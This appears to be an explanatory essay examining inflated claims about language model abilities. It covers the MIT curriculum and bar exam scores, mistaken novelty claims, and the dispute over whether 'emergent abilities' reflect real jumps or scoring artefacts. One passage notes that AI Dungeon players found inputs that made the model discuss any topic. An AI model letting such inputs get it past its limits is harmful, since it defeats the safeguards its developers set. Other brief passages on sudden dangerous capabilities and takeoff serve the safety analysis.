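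The paper spread quickly on Twitter, with headlines such as "GPT-4 scores 100% on MIT EECS Curriculum". Three final-year MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, began checking it the day after it appeared and became suspicious of the questions within two hours. Wccftech, a technology news site, reported their finding that ten of the questions could not be solved. GPT-4 could have got full marks on these only if the prompts contained the answers or the grading was wrong. The students found that some prompts did contain answers, because the solved examples the system added could include the question being tested, or one very like it, with its solution. They also found coding errors that garbled some prompts. The system also used the recorded answers to decide when to try another method.

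Chowdhuri and colleagues then reran GPT-4 on the questions without examples and had people grade the answers. Of the first 96 they checked, about 58 per cent were correct and 32 per cent wrong, and the rest were invalid or mostly correct. The paper had reported 90 per cent for the same kind of prompt. These results were provisional, and some of the graders were volunteers with doctorates who had contacted the students. With 96 questions, chance could move the result by about ten points either way. But even if all the invalid and mostly correct answers counted as correct, the score would be only 68 per cent.

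The published scores gave reason to suspect that the automatic grading was too lenient. Across the whole collection, GPT-4 was marked right on 91 per cent of open-ended questions but only 81 per cent of multiple-choice ones, where even a guess is sometimes correct. The multiple-choice questions may have been harder, but a grader that accepts plausible but wrong answers would produce the same pattern, because open-ended answers leave more room for judgement.

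Drori withdrew the paper nine days after posting it, saying the team lacked permission to release the data. That same day, three MIT professors among his co-authors stated that GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree. They said Drori had posted the paper without the consent of many co-authors and after warnings about problems that needed correcting.

In the students' recount, GPT-4 still solved more than half of a set of university questions without help, which would have seemed remarkable when GPT-3 was new. More recent systems have come closer to the original claim. According to Entrepreneur UK's *MIT report says AI can now complete most university assignments*, a report from the university found that AI can credibly complete most undergraduate assignments. This does not support the perfect score claimed in 2023, because the finding concerns later systems and a credible assignment is not necessarily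 correct.

### The bar exam and the ninetieth percentile

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had scored in the top 10 per cent on a simulated bar exam, the test that American lawyers take to qualify. The claim was based on a score of 297 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many states use. Daniel Katz and his colleagues had estimated GPT-4's performance on the exam but, as Fast Company Middle East noted, did not report a percentile. The exam's organisers do not publish percentiles, and OpenAI may have worked out the ranking itself.

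A percentile is the share of a group that a person or model outperformed, so it depends on the group. In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024), Eric Martínez, a doctoral student at MIT with a law degree, traced the figure to approximate conversions based on February sittings of the exam in Illinois. Many February candidates failed the exam the previous July, and they score much lower than candidates in general. Martínez therefore compared GPT-4 with other groups, and the table gives his approximate percentiles.

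| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois candidates in February | near 90th | – |
| Candidates in July | below 69th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 48th | 15th |

These rankings differ because they compare the same score with different groups of people. If three in ten candidates fail, for instance, a score that beats 48 per cent of those who pass also beats everyone who fails, and therefore about 64 per cent of all candidates. The 48th percentile among successful candidates is therefore a comfortable pass. Live Science's headline, *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, is fair, but a reader could easily take it to mean that GPT-4 did badly.

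Martínez's estimates also have weaknesses. His estimate for first-time candidates relies on several statistical assumptions, which he describes as conservative, and VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reported that the original researchers rejected his conclusion. The right comparison group also depends on the question. First-time candidates are a sensible group for comparing GPT-4 with new law graduates, while candidates who passed are more relevant to whether it writes like a qualified lawyer. The February candidates are probably not the best choice for any question.

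According to Tech Brew (2024), he also reproduced the multiple-choice result with his own simulation but questioned the original researchers' essay grading, since they had not used trained bar exam graders. The multiple-choice result is therefore the best-supported part of the claim. The essay percentiles in the table are based on the disputed essay score, so they could be too high or too low.

### Old knowledge presented as new

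Some claims are wrong because people credit a model with producing something new that was already in its training data or the published literature. In April 2023, the American television programme 60 Minutes reported that a Google model had taught itself Bengali, a language it had not been trained to know. James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, told the programme that after very little prompting in Bengali, the model could translate all of it. Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher who had worked at Google, pointed out that Google's description of the training data for PaLM, apparently the model in question, listed Bengali. Bengali made up a tiny fraction of the data, but the collection was so large that this was still a lot of text. Learning to translate from such a small share of the data was an achievement, but a less mysterious one than learning a language from nothing.

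In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an executive at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, which are questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website listing the problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that solved them. Weil deleted the announcement. The search was useful, since such papers can be old, obscure or written in different terms, but it did not show that GPT-5 could solve open problems. Claims about later mathematical results need their own evidence, and this mistake does not count against them.

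### Checks that would have caught the errors

Marcus and Davis could have avoided most of the selection problem by fixing their list of prompts before trying any of them and recording every result. It also helps if people with different expectations write the questions. In *Testing GPT-4 with math plugins*, Scott Aaronson describes an "adversarial collaboration" of this kind with Davis. Aaronson, a computer scientist on leave to work for OpenAI, was enthusiastic about language models, while Davis was often sceptical. Davis and Aaronson (2023) used two sets of problems by Davis and one by Aaronson, and published every problem with its answer. They acknowledged that the problems reflected their interests and tastes. Measuring a success rate for a whole subject requires more systematic sampling, but only 17.1 per cent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used any random sampling.

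Testers can find out what better prompting can achieve by adjusting the wording on practice questions, then using the final version once on new ones. They should include questions that a shortcut would get wrong. Davis (2022) did this after a LessWrong user reported that a suitable prompt made GPT-3 reject nonsensical questions. He suspected that it was rejecting anything unusual, so he asked it unusual questions that made sense.

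Researchers should not use the answer key until the model has submitted its final answer. Drori and colleagues could still have allowed Codex six attempts if it had to choose one as its final answer, for example by majority vote, but they should have given the GPT-3 model six attempts too. In the MIT curriculum study, searching the solved examples for test questions would have revealed the leaked answers.

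Automatic graders need to be checked against human graders. Bean and colleagues found that 17.1 per cent of benchmarks used a language model as a judge at least some of the time. They also used one to help choose articles for their review, but first compared its decisions with human ones on 50 articles. A similar check on 50 of GPT-4's answers would probably have cast doubt on the MIT result. Testers can also include a few unsolvable questions, since any credit for them reveals a leak or an unreliable grader.

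A comparison with people should give the raw score first, then who the people were and when they took the test. OpenAI's claim would have looked much less impressive if it had included the words "compared with February candidates in Illinois".

Checking a claim of novelty requires searching the training data or the literature, and usually asking a specialist. Google had already published a list of training languages that contradicted the Bengali claim, and one message to Bloom before the Erdős announcement would have clarified what "open" meant.

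## How some abilities came to be called emergent

Claims about emergence concern a series of models, whereas the disputed exam and coursework scores each concerned a single model. An often-cited example is the jump in arithmetic performance that Brown and colleagues saw between the two largest versions of GPT-3. Within two years, other researchers had generalized from such jumps to a claim about what happens when language models grow.

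### From one jump to a general pattern

At first, calling an ability "emergent" mainly meant that it was unexpected. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, quote a 2021 report in which Bommasani and colleagues called GPT-3's few-shot learning an emergent property, "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise". An ability can fit this description without a sudden rise in any score.

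Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, replied in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021) that Bommasani and colleagues had not followed the idea to its logical conclusion, and that emergence meant machine-learning systems could change quickly. In a later post, *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022), he defined emergence as qualitative change that arises from an increase in quantity, an idea he took from the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". Some of his examples were sharp, such as uranium, which sustains a chain reaction once there is enough of it in one place. Others, such as specialisation, were more continuous. He used the term "phase transition" only for the sharp ones, so in his usage an ability could emerge gradually.

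In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic argued that a specific ability can appear abruptly, even though a model's loss falls predictably with scale and its average performance tends to improve. They compared this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a single day. The group included Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper.

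One of their examples was GPT-3's three-digit addition. Accuracy stayed under 1 per cent in the smaller models, then rose to 8 and then 80 per cent as the models grew. They wrote that arithmetic ability appears "after several orders of magnitude of nothing". Another was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing gets 25 per cent. Small versions of Gopher, a DeepMind model, scored under 30 per cent, and the full version, with 280 billion parameters, scored 60. They also cited Google models that write computer programs. When the number of parameters doubled from 68 to 138 billion, the share of programs that worked rose from 6 to 13 per cent.

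The programming example shows a change over the narrowest range of model sizes, but the change is modest. The two dramatic jumps occur between model sizes that are much further apart. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledged that it was unclear when or why such jumps happen.

### BIG-bench's measures of a breakthrough

BIG-bench, a benchmark from 2022, made it possible to look for jumps in many tasks at once. It was the joint work of 450 authors from 132 institutions, according to *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), a thesis by one of them, and its 204 tasks were meant to be too hard for the models of the time. The team measured how regularly the scores on each task rose with model size, using two quantities called linearity and breakthroughness. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, give the formulas:

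linearity = I / √(mean of the squared steps)

breakthroughness = I / √(median of the squared steps)

A step is the difference in score between one model and the next larger one. I is the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the larger of the two models has the lowest score.

If scores rise by 80 points over eight models in seven equal steps of 11.4 points, linearity and breakthroughness are both 7. If six of the steps are instead 1 point each and the other is 74, linearity falls to 2.9 because the large step dominates the mean, while breakthroughness rises to 80 because the median step is 1 point.

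Neither formula includes model size, so the step from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters counts the same as the much smaller step from 6.7 billion to 13 billion. Breakthroughness can also be very high when scores barely change. If six steps add 0.01 points each and one adds 2 points, breakthroughness is 206, higher than for the 80-point rise. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) used both measures but found them insufficient on their own, so the curves were also checked by eye. The final selection was 12 tasks with linear improvement and 6 with a breakthrough.

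The BIG-bench team found that performance tended to improve gradually on tasks that rely heavily on knowledge or memory. The team linked breakthroughs, or sudden jumps in performance, to tasks with several steps and tasks with brittle scoring rules, where a small change in the answer can change the score completely.

### The definition and the test

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) made the best-known version of the claim. It collected results from earlier papers and called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Read literally, this definition includes abilities that grow slowly. As CSET remarks, professional basketball players have abilities that they lacked at the age of five, but they acquired them through many small improvements.

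In practice, Wei and colleagues used a stricter test. They plotted scores against training compute and looked for curves that stayed close to random guessing up to some threshold and then rose well above it. They called this a phase transition, which removed Steinhardt's distinction between emergence and sharp change. The table shows some of the thresholds they found.

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
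|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Benefit from written-out reasoning in word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Truthful answers (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

In the Word in Context test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With one example in the prompt, GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size. Brown and colleagues suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM later beat chance without such a change, but only in its largest version, with 540 billion parameters. GPT-3's failure was therefore weak evidence of a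 limit to its kind of model. Because PaLM was also trained on different data, comparing it with GPT-3 cannot show that size made the difference. Comparing the largest PaLM with the 62-billion-parameter version, which was trained on the same amount of text, provides better evidence that it did.

Wei and colleagues counted any technique as emergent if it was useless or harmful in smaller models and helpful in larger ones. Writing out reasoning fit this definition because models did better on word problems with it than when answering directly only above about 10²³ FLOP of training compute.

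They also sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks. Any numerical limit for "near-random" performance would have been arbitrary, so two of them looked at the curves together and labelled a task emergent only if they both agreed. They counted 67 tasks as emergent and 58 as improving smoothly. On another 45, no model did better than chance, and the remaining 40 did not fit any of these groups.

In *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, Wei added 51 subjects from MMLU, twelve techniques such as written-out reasoning, and a few single tests. The total overstates the variety, since high-school microeconomics and high-school macroeconomics count as two abilities although they are sections of the same exam. For 44 of the MMLU subjects, the evidence is a difference between two versions of Chinchilla, another DeepMind model, the larger of which used 66 times as much training compute. Wei concluded that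 further scaling would unlock more abilities, which he found "super exciting".

### Why the threshold moves

Wei and colleagues put the threshold for three-digit addition at 13 billion parameters, although they used the same scores in which Brown and colleagues had seen a jump between 13 billion and 175 billion. The 13-billion-parameter model answered 8 per cent of the problems correctly, far more than guessing would achieve, so it passes the test, but most of the improvement came at the next size. Anyone who required half of the answers to be right would put the threshold at 175 billion. In two-digit addition, even the smallest models did a little better than chance, so the series has no clear starting point for that ability.

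Whether arithmetic counts as emergent depends just as much on the choice of test. Wei and colleagues gave BIG-bench's arithmetic tasks widely different labels. They listed "modified arithmetic" as emerging at 13 billion parameters in GPT-3 and at 68 billion in LaMDA, and "arithmetic" as emerging at 1 billion. Scores on five versions of "simple arithmetic" rose smoothly, and no model beat chance on "multistep arithmetic".

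A threshold can also appear only at a scale where somebody has trained a model. In the series that Wei and colleagues used, the largest GPT-3 took 14 times as much compute as the second largest, and the largest Gopher 43 times as much. PaLM came in three sizes, which differed by a factor of about eight or nine from one to the next. An ability that improved steadily across any of these gaps would look sudden on the graph. Rogers and Luccioni consider this an even bigger problem for claims of sharpness than the choice of scoring rule, and expect that intermediate sizes would often reveal a smooth transition. That is plausible, but without results from those sizes, nobody can tell whether a rise was smooth or sharp.

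### What Wei and colleagues conceded

Many later summaries left out the 2022 paper's caveats. Wei and colleagues warned that exact-match scoring "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". A model may get steadily better at each part of a long answer but still score zero until it gets every part right. They doubted that this was the whole explanation, because scores also jumped on multiple-choice tasks, where the final answer has no parts to combine.

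They took six BIG-bench tasks on which LaMDA's scores had risen sharply and measured the model's loss on the correct answers. Versions with up to 27 billion parameters scored about as well as guessing, but the loss fell steadily as the model grew, so it was improving in some way that the scores didn't reflect. In the three tasks where the model writes its own answer, the loss also began to fall faster at about the size where the scores began to rise sharply.

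On the three multiple-choice tasks, the average log-probability rose with model size for the wrong options as well as the right one, because larger models gave fewer options a probability close to zero. The two averages separated only at the size where accuracy began to rise, so a falling loss did not mean that the model was getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Wei and colleagues also rescored three of the written tasks with measures that give partial credit, and the jumps remained. But some of these measures count matching words, so they would give little or no credit for a number with one wrong digit. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used finer measures and argued that the scoring rule creates the jumps.

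Wei and colleagues also conceded that scale was not the only factor. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, including a reading test and a puzzle in which emojis stand for a film, GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA did about as well as guessing. A 62-billion-parameter PaLM did better than chance, with about a third as many parameters as GPT-3, less than half as many as LaMDA, and slightly less training compute than GPT-3. Wei and colleagues suggested that PaLM might have had better training data, with more code and more languages than LaMDA's, or might have benefited from design changes such as splitting numbers into digits.

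Later training methods can also give smaller models an ability previously seen only in larger ones. At first, fine-tuning models to follow instructions worsened the performance of those with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at around 68 billion. Soon afterwards, other researchers obtained similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion parameters and a different architecture. Wei and colleagues therefore denied that any ability requires a specific scale. The thresholds in their table apply to particular models, trained and tested in particular ways in the early 2020s.

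### Different meanings of "emergent"

Some people call an ability emergent if nobody trained the model specifically for it. In this sense nearly everything a language model can do is emergent, which is why CSET treats emergence as the rule in neural networks. Rogers and Luccioni point out that this definition could mean either that the training data contained nothing relevant to the ability or only that the developers did not know what the data contained. They knew of no evidence for emergence in the stronger sense, and nobody had a method for tracing an answer to everything relevant in the training text. In the weaker sense, they wrote, training a language model is an expensive way to discover what is on the web. For example, ChatGPT's plausible but often illegal chess moves are not very surprising, because many records of chess games are online.

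Wei and colleagues' formal definition requires only that an ability be absent in small models and present in large ones. Contamination could produce this pattern. If the training data include questions like those in the test, a larger model can memorise more of them and may pass where a smaller one fails.

Some people use "emergent" to mean that an ability appears sharply, or that nobody could have predicted it. Wei and colleagues went quickly from saying that an ability is absent in small models to saying that it is unpredictable, writing that emergent abilities "thus" cannot be predicted by simple extrapolation. Extending a flat line of scores would miss the ability, but a forecast might still be possible from another measure, such as the loss on the correct answers, which was already changing while the scores were flat.

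The oldest meaning of "emergent" comes from the study of complex systems. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) traces the term's use for neural networks to John Hopfield, who suggested in 1982 that stable memories and the ability to form categories might arise collectively in a large system of simple parts. In this sense, an emergent property belongs to the whole system and is hard to see in any of its parts, but it need not appear suddenly.

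In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue for using the word only in a stricter version of this meaning. They define emergence as a reorganisation of a system that makes a new and shorter description possible. For example, an engineer can use pressure and other bulk properties to predict how water flows, without following every molecule. For a language model, the corresponding evidence would be a small set of internal variables that explains how the model performs a task and makes most of the detail in its parameters irrelevant. Under this definition, a jump in a score is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. To show why it is not sufficient, they describe a computer program that fails until its programmer adds the last loop. Its performance then improves discontinuously, but they do not count this as emergence.

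They also distinguish between ways order can arise. Water molecules are simple and nearly identical, so the patterns in a flowing liquid come from their interactions. A language model takes in a vast amount of human knowledge, and training adjusts every parameter individually. Its abilities might therefore be closer to something that training has programmed in, and its outward behaviour is not enough to show whether they are. The more information about the world the training text contains, the weaker the case for emergence.

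One candidate that Krakauer and colleagues discuss is OthelloGPT, a small model that learned from lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside it, although nobody had shown it a board. Krakauer and colleagues consider the case suggestive but unproven. A later analysis described the representation as a large collection of separate heuristics, and there was only weak evidence that the model used it to choose moves.

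The helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in GPT-J might be a better candidate for arithmetic, because their interventions showed that the model uses it to add. But to connect it with scale, researchers would have to show that smaller models lack the helix and that it appears at the size where models begin to add accurately.

Krakauer and colleagues' criterion makes "emergent" more informative, and by that criterion the evidence for emergent abilities in language models is incomplete. But it changes the question from what a model can do to what happens inside it. Someone who wants to know whether the next model will be able to do something the current one cannot is asking about performance. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of which tasks a model can master just by growing and which require a reorganisation.

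### Dangerous abilities

Performance mattered most to people concerned with AI safety. If a dangerous ability grows gradually, developers will see a weak form of it in one model and can prepare safeguards before they train the next. If it appears abruptly, they get no warning from the smaller model's harmless results. Ganguli and colleagues said that their examples were fairly innocuous, but that harmful abilities might appear in the same way and be hard to anticipate. CSET gave the then hypothetical example of models that suddenly become able to find and exploit critical weaknesses in software.

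On the forum LessWrong, a user who shared *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* related it to the debate over a "hard takeoff", in which an AI suddenly crosses a threshold of general intelligence. The user had argued against that idea and did not think the paper settled it, but called the paper strong evidence that language models often make surprising jumps. The paper is much weaker evidence for a jump in general intelligence because, as Ganguli and colleagues had stressed, a score can jump on one task while performance across many tasks improves smoothly.

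Developers can also overlook an ability that a finished model already has. Ganguli and colleagues pointed to the adventure game AI Dungeon, whose players found inputs that made it discuss any topic, which let them use GPT-3's other abilities. Better forecasts from smaller models would not have prevented this. A risk can also be serious without appearing suddenly. Wei and colleagues noted that GPT-3 models became more likely to repeat common human falsehoods as they grew, and wrote that such risks matter whether or not they are emergent.

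The wide gaps between model sizes weaken the scientific claim that abilities appear sharply, but they do less to weaken the practical worry that a new model's abilities will surprise its developer. A developer that trains each model with ten times the compute of the last sees the whole change at once, even if intermediate models would have shown a gradual rise. To anticipate the change, it would have to train and test some of those models too.

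## How a scoring rule can produce a sudden jump

Both the BIG-bench team and Wei and colleagues had already suggested that an all-or-nothing scoring rule can make gradual improvement look like a sudden jump. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Stanford researchers Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo put this idea into formulas, tested it, and argued that it explains many of the published jumps.

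"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" uses "emergent ability" more narrowly than many others do, to mean a sharp and unpredictable change in a model family's results on a specific task. So it does not dispute that larger models can do things that smaller ones cannot.

### From a smooth probability to a steep score

The argument begins with the loss on a single token of the answer. Schaeffer and colleagues assume that it falls smoothly as models grow, for example by the power law

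loss = (N/c)^α

where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is negative. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability p that the model gives to the right token, it follows that

p = exp(−loss)

and p rises smoothly towards 1. Now let the answer have L tokens, and suppose that the model gets each one right with probability p, whatever happens with the others. The two scoring rules then give

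accuracy ≈ p^L

token edit distance ≈ L(1 − p)

The table applies both formulas to an answer of five tokens.

| Chance of a correct token (p) | Accuracy (exact match) | Token edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

From each row to the next, p rises by 0.2 and the edit distance falls by one token, but accuracy rises by 3 percentage points, then 14, then 42. Longer answers make the curve steeper. With 20 tokens, a model with p = 0.9 gets 12 per cent of the answers right, and one with p = 0.99 gets 82 per cent.

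The formulas can also be used to estimate p from the GPT-3 scores that started the dispute. In increasing order of size, the three largest models scored less than 1 per cent, 8.4 per cent and 80.2 per cent on three-digit addition. If every answer had three one-digit tokens, p would be less than 0.22, about 0.44 and about 0.93. These estimates are rough, because about half of the answers have four digits and GPT-3's tokens can hold more than one digit. The rise from 0.44 to 0.93 is still large, but it comes with a thirteenfold increase in model size and looks much less like an ability appearing from nothing than the raw scores do.

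Schaeffer and colleagues give too little support for the assumption that the loss falls smoothly. They point to scaling laws, but those describe the average loss over all kinds of text. For p to rise from 0.3 to 0.9, the loss has to fall by a factor of 11. At the rate that Kaplan and colleagues measured for ordinary text, this would take nearly 50 doublings of the model's size. The loss on the digits of a sum must therefore have fallen far faster than the average, and a smooth average does not show that it fell smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues say they use the power law only as an illustration, but their argument still depends on a smooth fall of some kind, which researchers have to check for each task.

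Miranda went further in an interview published by AIhub (2024), a news site about AI research. He said that the model predicts sharp jumps even for single-token answers, because accuracy is then the exponential of the negative loss. This point is weaker than it seems, because the formulas make the edit distance for a one-token answer exactly 1 minus the accuracy. The two curves are therefore equally steep, and the choice between the two scoring rules matters only for longer answers.

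### Small tests

A low score is also harder to measure than a high one. If a model gets a fraction a of all possible questions right, the chance that it gets none right in a test of n questions is

(1 − a)ⁿ

At p = 0.3 and five tokens, a is 0.00243, and a test of 100 questions has about a 78 per cent chance of recording no correct answers. On a graph, the model would appear unable to do the task. A tester would need more than 1,200 questions for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one correct answer.

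Scoring by edit distance requires far fewer questions. A model with p = 0.2 would be 4.0 changes away from the right answer on average, compared with 3.5 for a model with p = 0.3. With 100 questions, chance would move either average by only about 0.2, so the test would probably reveal the improvement. If the same test were scored by exact match, the expected number of correct answers would be 0.03 for the first model and 0.24 for the second, and most likely both would score zero.

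Schaeffer and colleagues treat small tests as a secondary cause of apparent jumps, but test size cannot have contributed much to the original jump, because Brown and colleagues used 2,000 problems per task. A model with a true accuracy of 0.24 per cent has less than a 1 per cent chance of getting all 2,000 wrong.

### Rescoring GPT-3's sums

If this argument is right, scoring the same answers by edit distance should turn a jump into a gradual improvement. A larger test should also show that small models score above zero even by exact match. As answers get longer, accuracy should fall by a roughly constant factor with each added token, while edit distance should grow roughly in proportion to length.

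Schaeffer and colleagues tested these predictions on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. They used the four GPT-3 family models that OpenAI was then selling access to, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The family included InstructGPT, a version further trained to follow instructions, so these were not simply the 2020 models.

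When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy jumped at the largest model, but the edit distance of the same answers improved gradually across all four sizes. After the team generated more test problems, every model scored above chance by exact match, and accuracy fell with answer length about as predicted.

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, found this less convincing. They pointed out that several of the edit-distance curves are irregular, and that Schaeffer and colleagues called the match between formula and data "qualitative" without giving error bounds or a statistical test. They also objected to the logarithmic vertical axis on the graph of the enlarged test. On such an axis, the step from 10 to 100 per cent takes up the same space as the step from 0.1 to 1 per cent, so a steep rise can look like a steady slope.

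The logarithmic axis is a sensible way to show that small models score slightly above zero, but it does not make the later rise any smaller. The formula itself predicts a steep rise in accuracy. The enlarged test therefore supports the claim that improvement began earlier than people had noticed, and Berti and colleagues are right that the jump in accuracy did not "evaporate", the word used in the graph's caption.

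Another difficulty is that the largest model had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, and the experiment omitted the 13-billion-parameter model between them, which Brown and colleagues had tested. This gap makes it as hard to tell whether edit distance improved smoothly as whether accuracy rose sharply. The rescoring does show that the smaller models' answers were already getting closer to the right ones while their accuracy was near zero.

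### Errors that depend on one another

The formula p^L assumes that a mistake in one token doesn't make a mistake in the next more likely. It also assumes a constant error rate. Schaeffer and colleagues admit in a footnote that the first assumption is not true, and in an appendix that the second is "empirically false". They defend both as approximations that reproduce the published curves.

How much this matters depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. Suppose an answer has five tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p = 0.5. If the errors are independent, the model gets about 3 per cent of answers right. If the tokens were always all right or all wrong together, it would get 50 per cent right. The average edit distance would be 2.5 in both cases, because the average does not depend on how the errors are grouped. In the all-or-nothing case, accuracy would equal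 p, so exact match could not turn a gradual improvement in p into a jump.

Errors can also be concentrated in one part of an answer. *Tokenization counts* (2024), a study of addition in leading models of the time, found a group of problems in which the first three digits of the answer were always right. Those digits made up the first token, and the errors followed a fixed pattern around the fourth digit. If a single token determines whether an answer is right, accuracy is the chance of getting that token right. A steep rise in accuracy would then mean a steep rise in that chance. Edit distance would also improve steeply, but by a smaller fraction of its total range.

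In written-out solutions, one unlucky token can lead to a wrong answer. *Critical Tokens Matter* (2024) examined 100 wrong solutions by the model Llama3-8B to problems from MATH. The researchers restarted each solution 64 times from every token. Every solution contained a token after which no restart reached the right answer, and restarts from later points almost never did. In one solution, this token was the word "owed", which led the reasoning astray.

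The existence of such a token is not very surprising, because a solution rarely recovers after stating a wrong final answer. It is more informative that these tokens are not necessarily mistakes themselves, because a formula that multiplies the chances of separate mistakes does not account for a harmless-looking word that makes the rest of the solution go wrong.

For short sums, the approximation may be good enough. Schaeffer and colleagues found that accuracy fell by a roughly constant factor with each extra digit, as expected if errors are independent. But longer answers also come from larger numbers, which may be harder to work with for other reasons. The formula explains how exact match can produce a jump, but its predictions for any particular task need checking.

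### Credit for a nearly right sum

Berti and colleagues also question whether edit distance measures arithmetic at all. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, so a model that answers 2724 has one wrong token but is off by 7,000. Conversely, the sum of 4999 and 5001 is 10000, and the answer 9999 is off by only 1 but needs five changes to correct.

Miranda defended partial credit in the AIhub interview by saying that schools give it too. A pupil who forgets to carry a 1 still earns marks, and nobody concludes that the pupil cannot do mathematics. This is a fair answer to the complaint about numerical size, since someone adding column by column can make one small slip and be off by thousands. But a teacher gives the marks for the working on the page, and a language model that writes only the answer leaves none to mark. A nearly right answer may come from a method that could never produce a right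 one.

For instance, a program adding two four-digit numbers with a five-digit total could write 1 as the first digit, which is always correct, work out the last digit properly and guess the other three. Its answers would be, on average, no more than 2.7 changes away from the right one, compared with up to 4.5 for a program that guessed all five digits, but only one in a thousand would be entirely right. If a model made the same progress as it got larger, its edit-distance curve could slope gently down even though it had learned nothing about carrying.

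*One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) reports a practical case of the same problem. It examines a technique that speeds up language models by letting them produce easy tokens before all their layers have run. Developers often judge such techniques by how many tokens match the unmodified model's. Arithmetic problems looked the safest of seven kinds of text by this kind of measure, because the prose around the numbers is formulaic and easy to predict. But the answer depends on a few tokens, and an error in any of them makes it wrong.

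Jason Wei replied to the critics in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He accepted that some jumps turn into smooth curves under another measure, but thought this did little to reduce their significance. He argued that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. The answer 37 may be closer than −2.591, but he thought that giving it partial credit does not help test whether a model can add, and that any rule for doing so would be arbitrary.

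Wei is right from the point of view of a person who needs a sum done. If one model answers 3 per cent of sums correctly and the next answers 59 per cent, the difference is real and useful to that person, however accuracy on individual digits changed beforehand. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a blog post on the dispute, compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump increases gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises from almost zero to almost 100 per cent within a short period.

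Many practical tasks resemble the hurdle because every step must succeed. In a LessWrong discussion with the same title as the paper, *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?*, one participant said that people might be fine if an AI could design 90 per cent of a pathogen but die if it could design all of it. The participant still found the paper encouraging because a measure that rises gradually could provide a warning before the last step.

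Wei's objection does not bear on why a score jumped, though. If the chance of getting each digit right rose steadily with model size, there was no sudden change in the model at the size where accuracy jumped. Exact match is the better measure of whether someone can use the answers, but a measure of partial success is usually better for finding when the model began to improve.

Measures that give partial credit can also produce a sudden jump. The translation measure BLEU compares a model's text with a reference translation by counting matching single words, pairs, triples and runs of four words, then combines the four proportions by multiplying them, so the score is zero if any proportion is zero. For example, Schaeffer and colleagues note that the three-word text "hello there general" can score zero against an identical reference because it contains no run of four. This analysis, which they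 added to the final version of their paper, weakens one of the arguments for real jumps, because BLEU was among the partial-credit measures under which Wei and colleagues and others had still seen sharp rises.

### The BIG-bench count

Most of the abilities on Wei's list were not arithmetic, and people outside the companies could not get new answers from most of the models. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore used the published BIG-bench results. They reasoned that a real change in a model should appear under any reasonable measure, while a jump produced by the scoring should appear only under some.

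They first applied BIG-bench's breakthroughness formula, which they renamed "emergence score", to every combination of task, measure and model family. Possible jumps appeared under at most 5 of 39 measures. They then examined the cases that Wei had labelled by hand. These involved 4 of the 39 measures, and exact match and multiple-choice accuracy accounted for more than 92 per cent of the cases.

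Berti and colleagues criticise the first count for its strict threshold, an emergence score above 100. Four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent get an emergence score of only 8.5, although most people would call the step from 20 to 90 a jump. The count based on Wei's labels does not use this threshold and gave almost the same result, so the objection weakens the finding only a little.

The 92 per cent figure does not by itself show that the scoring caused the jumps. If nearly all BIG-bench tasks used exact match or multiple-choice accuracy as their main measure, nearly all jumps would occur under those two even if the scoring had nothing to do with them. Schaeffer and colleagues do not compare how common the two measures were among tasks with and without a jump, but they do point out that BIG-bench often scores the same task in several ways and that the other measures rarely showed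 jumps.

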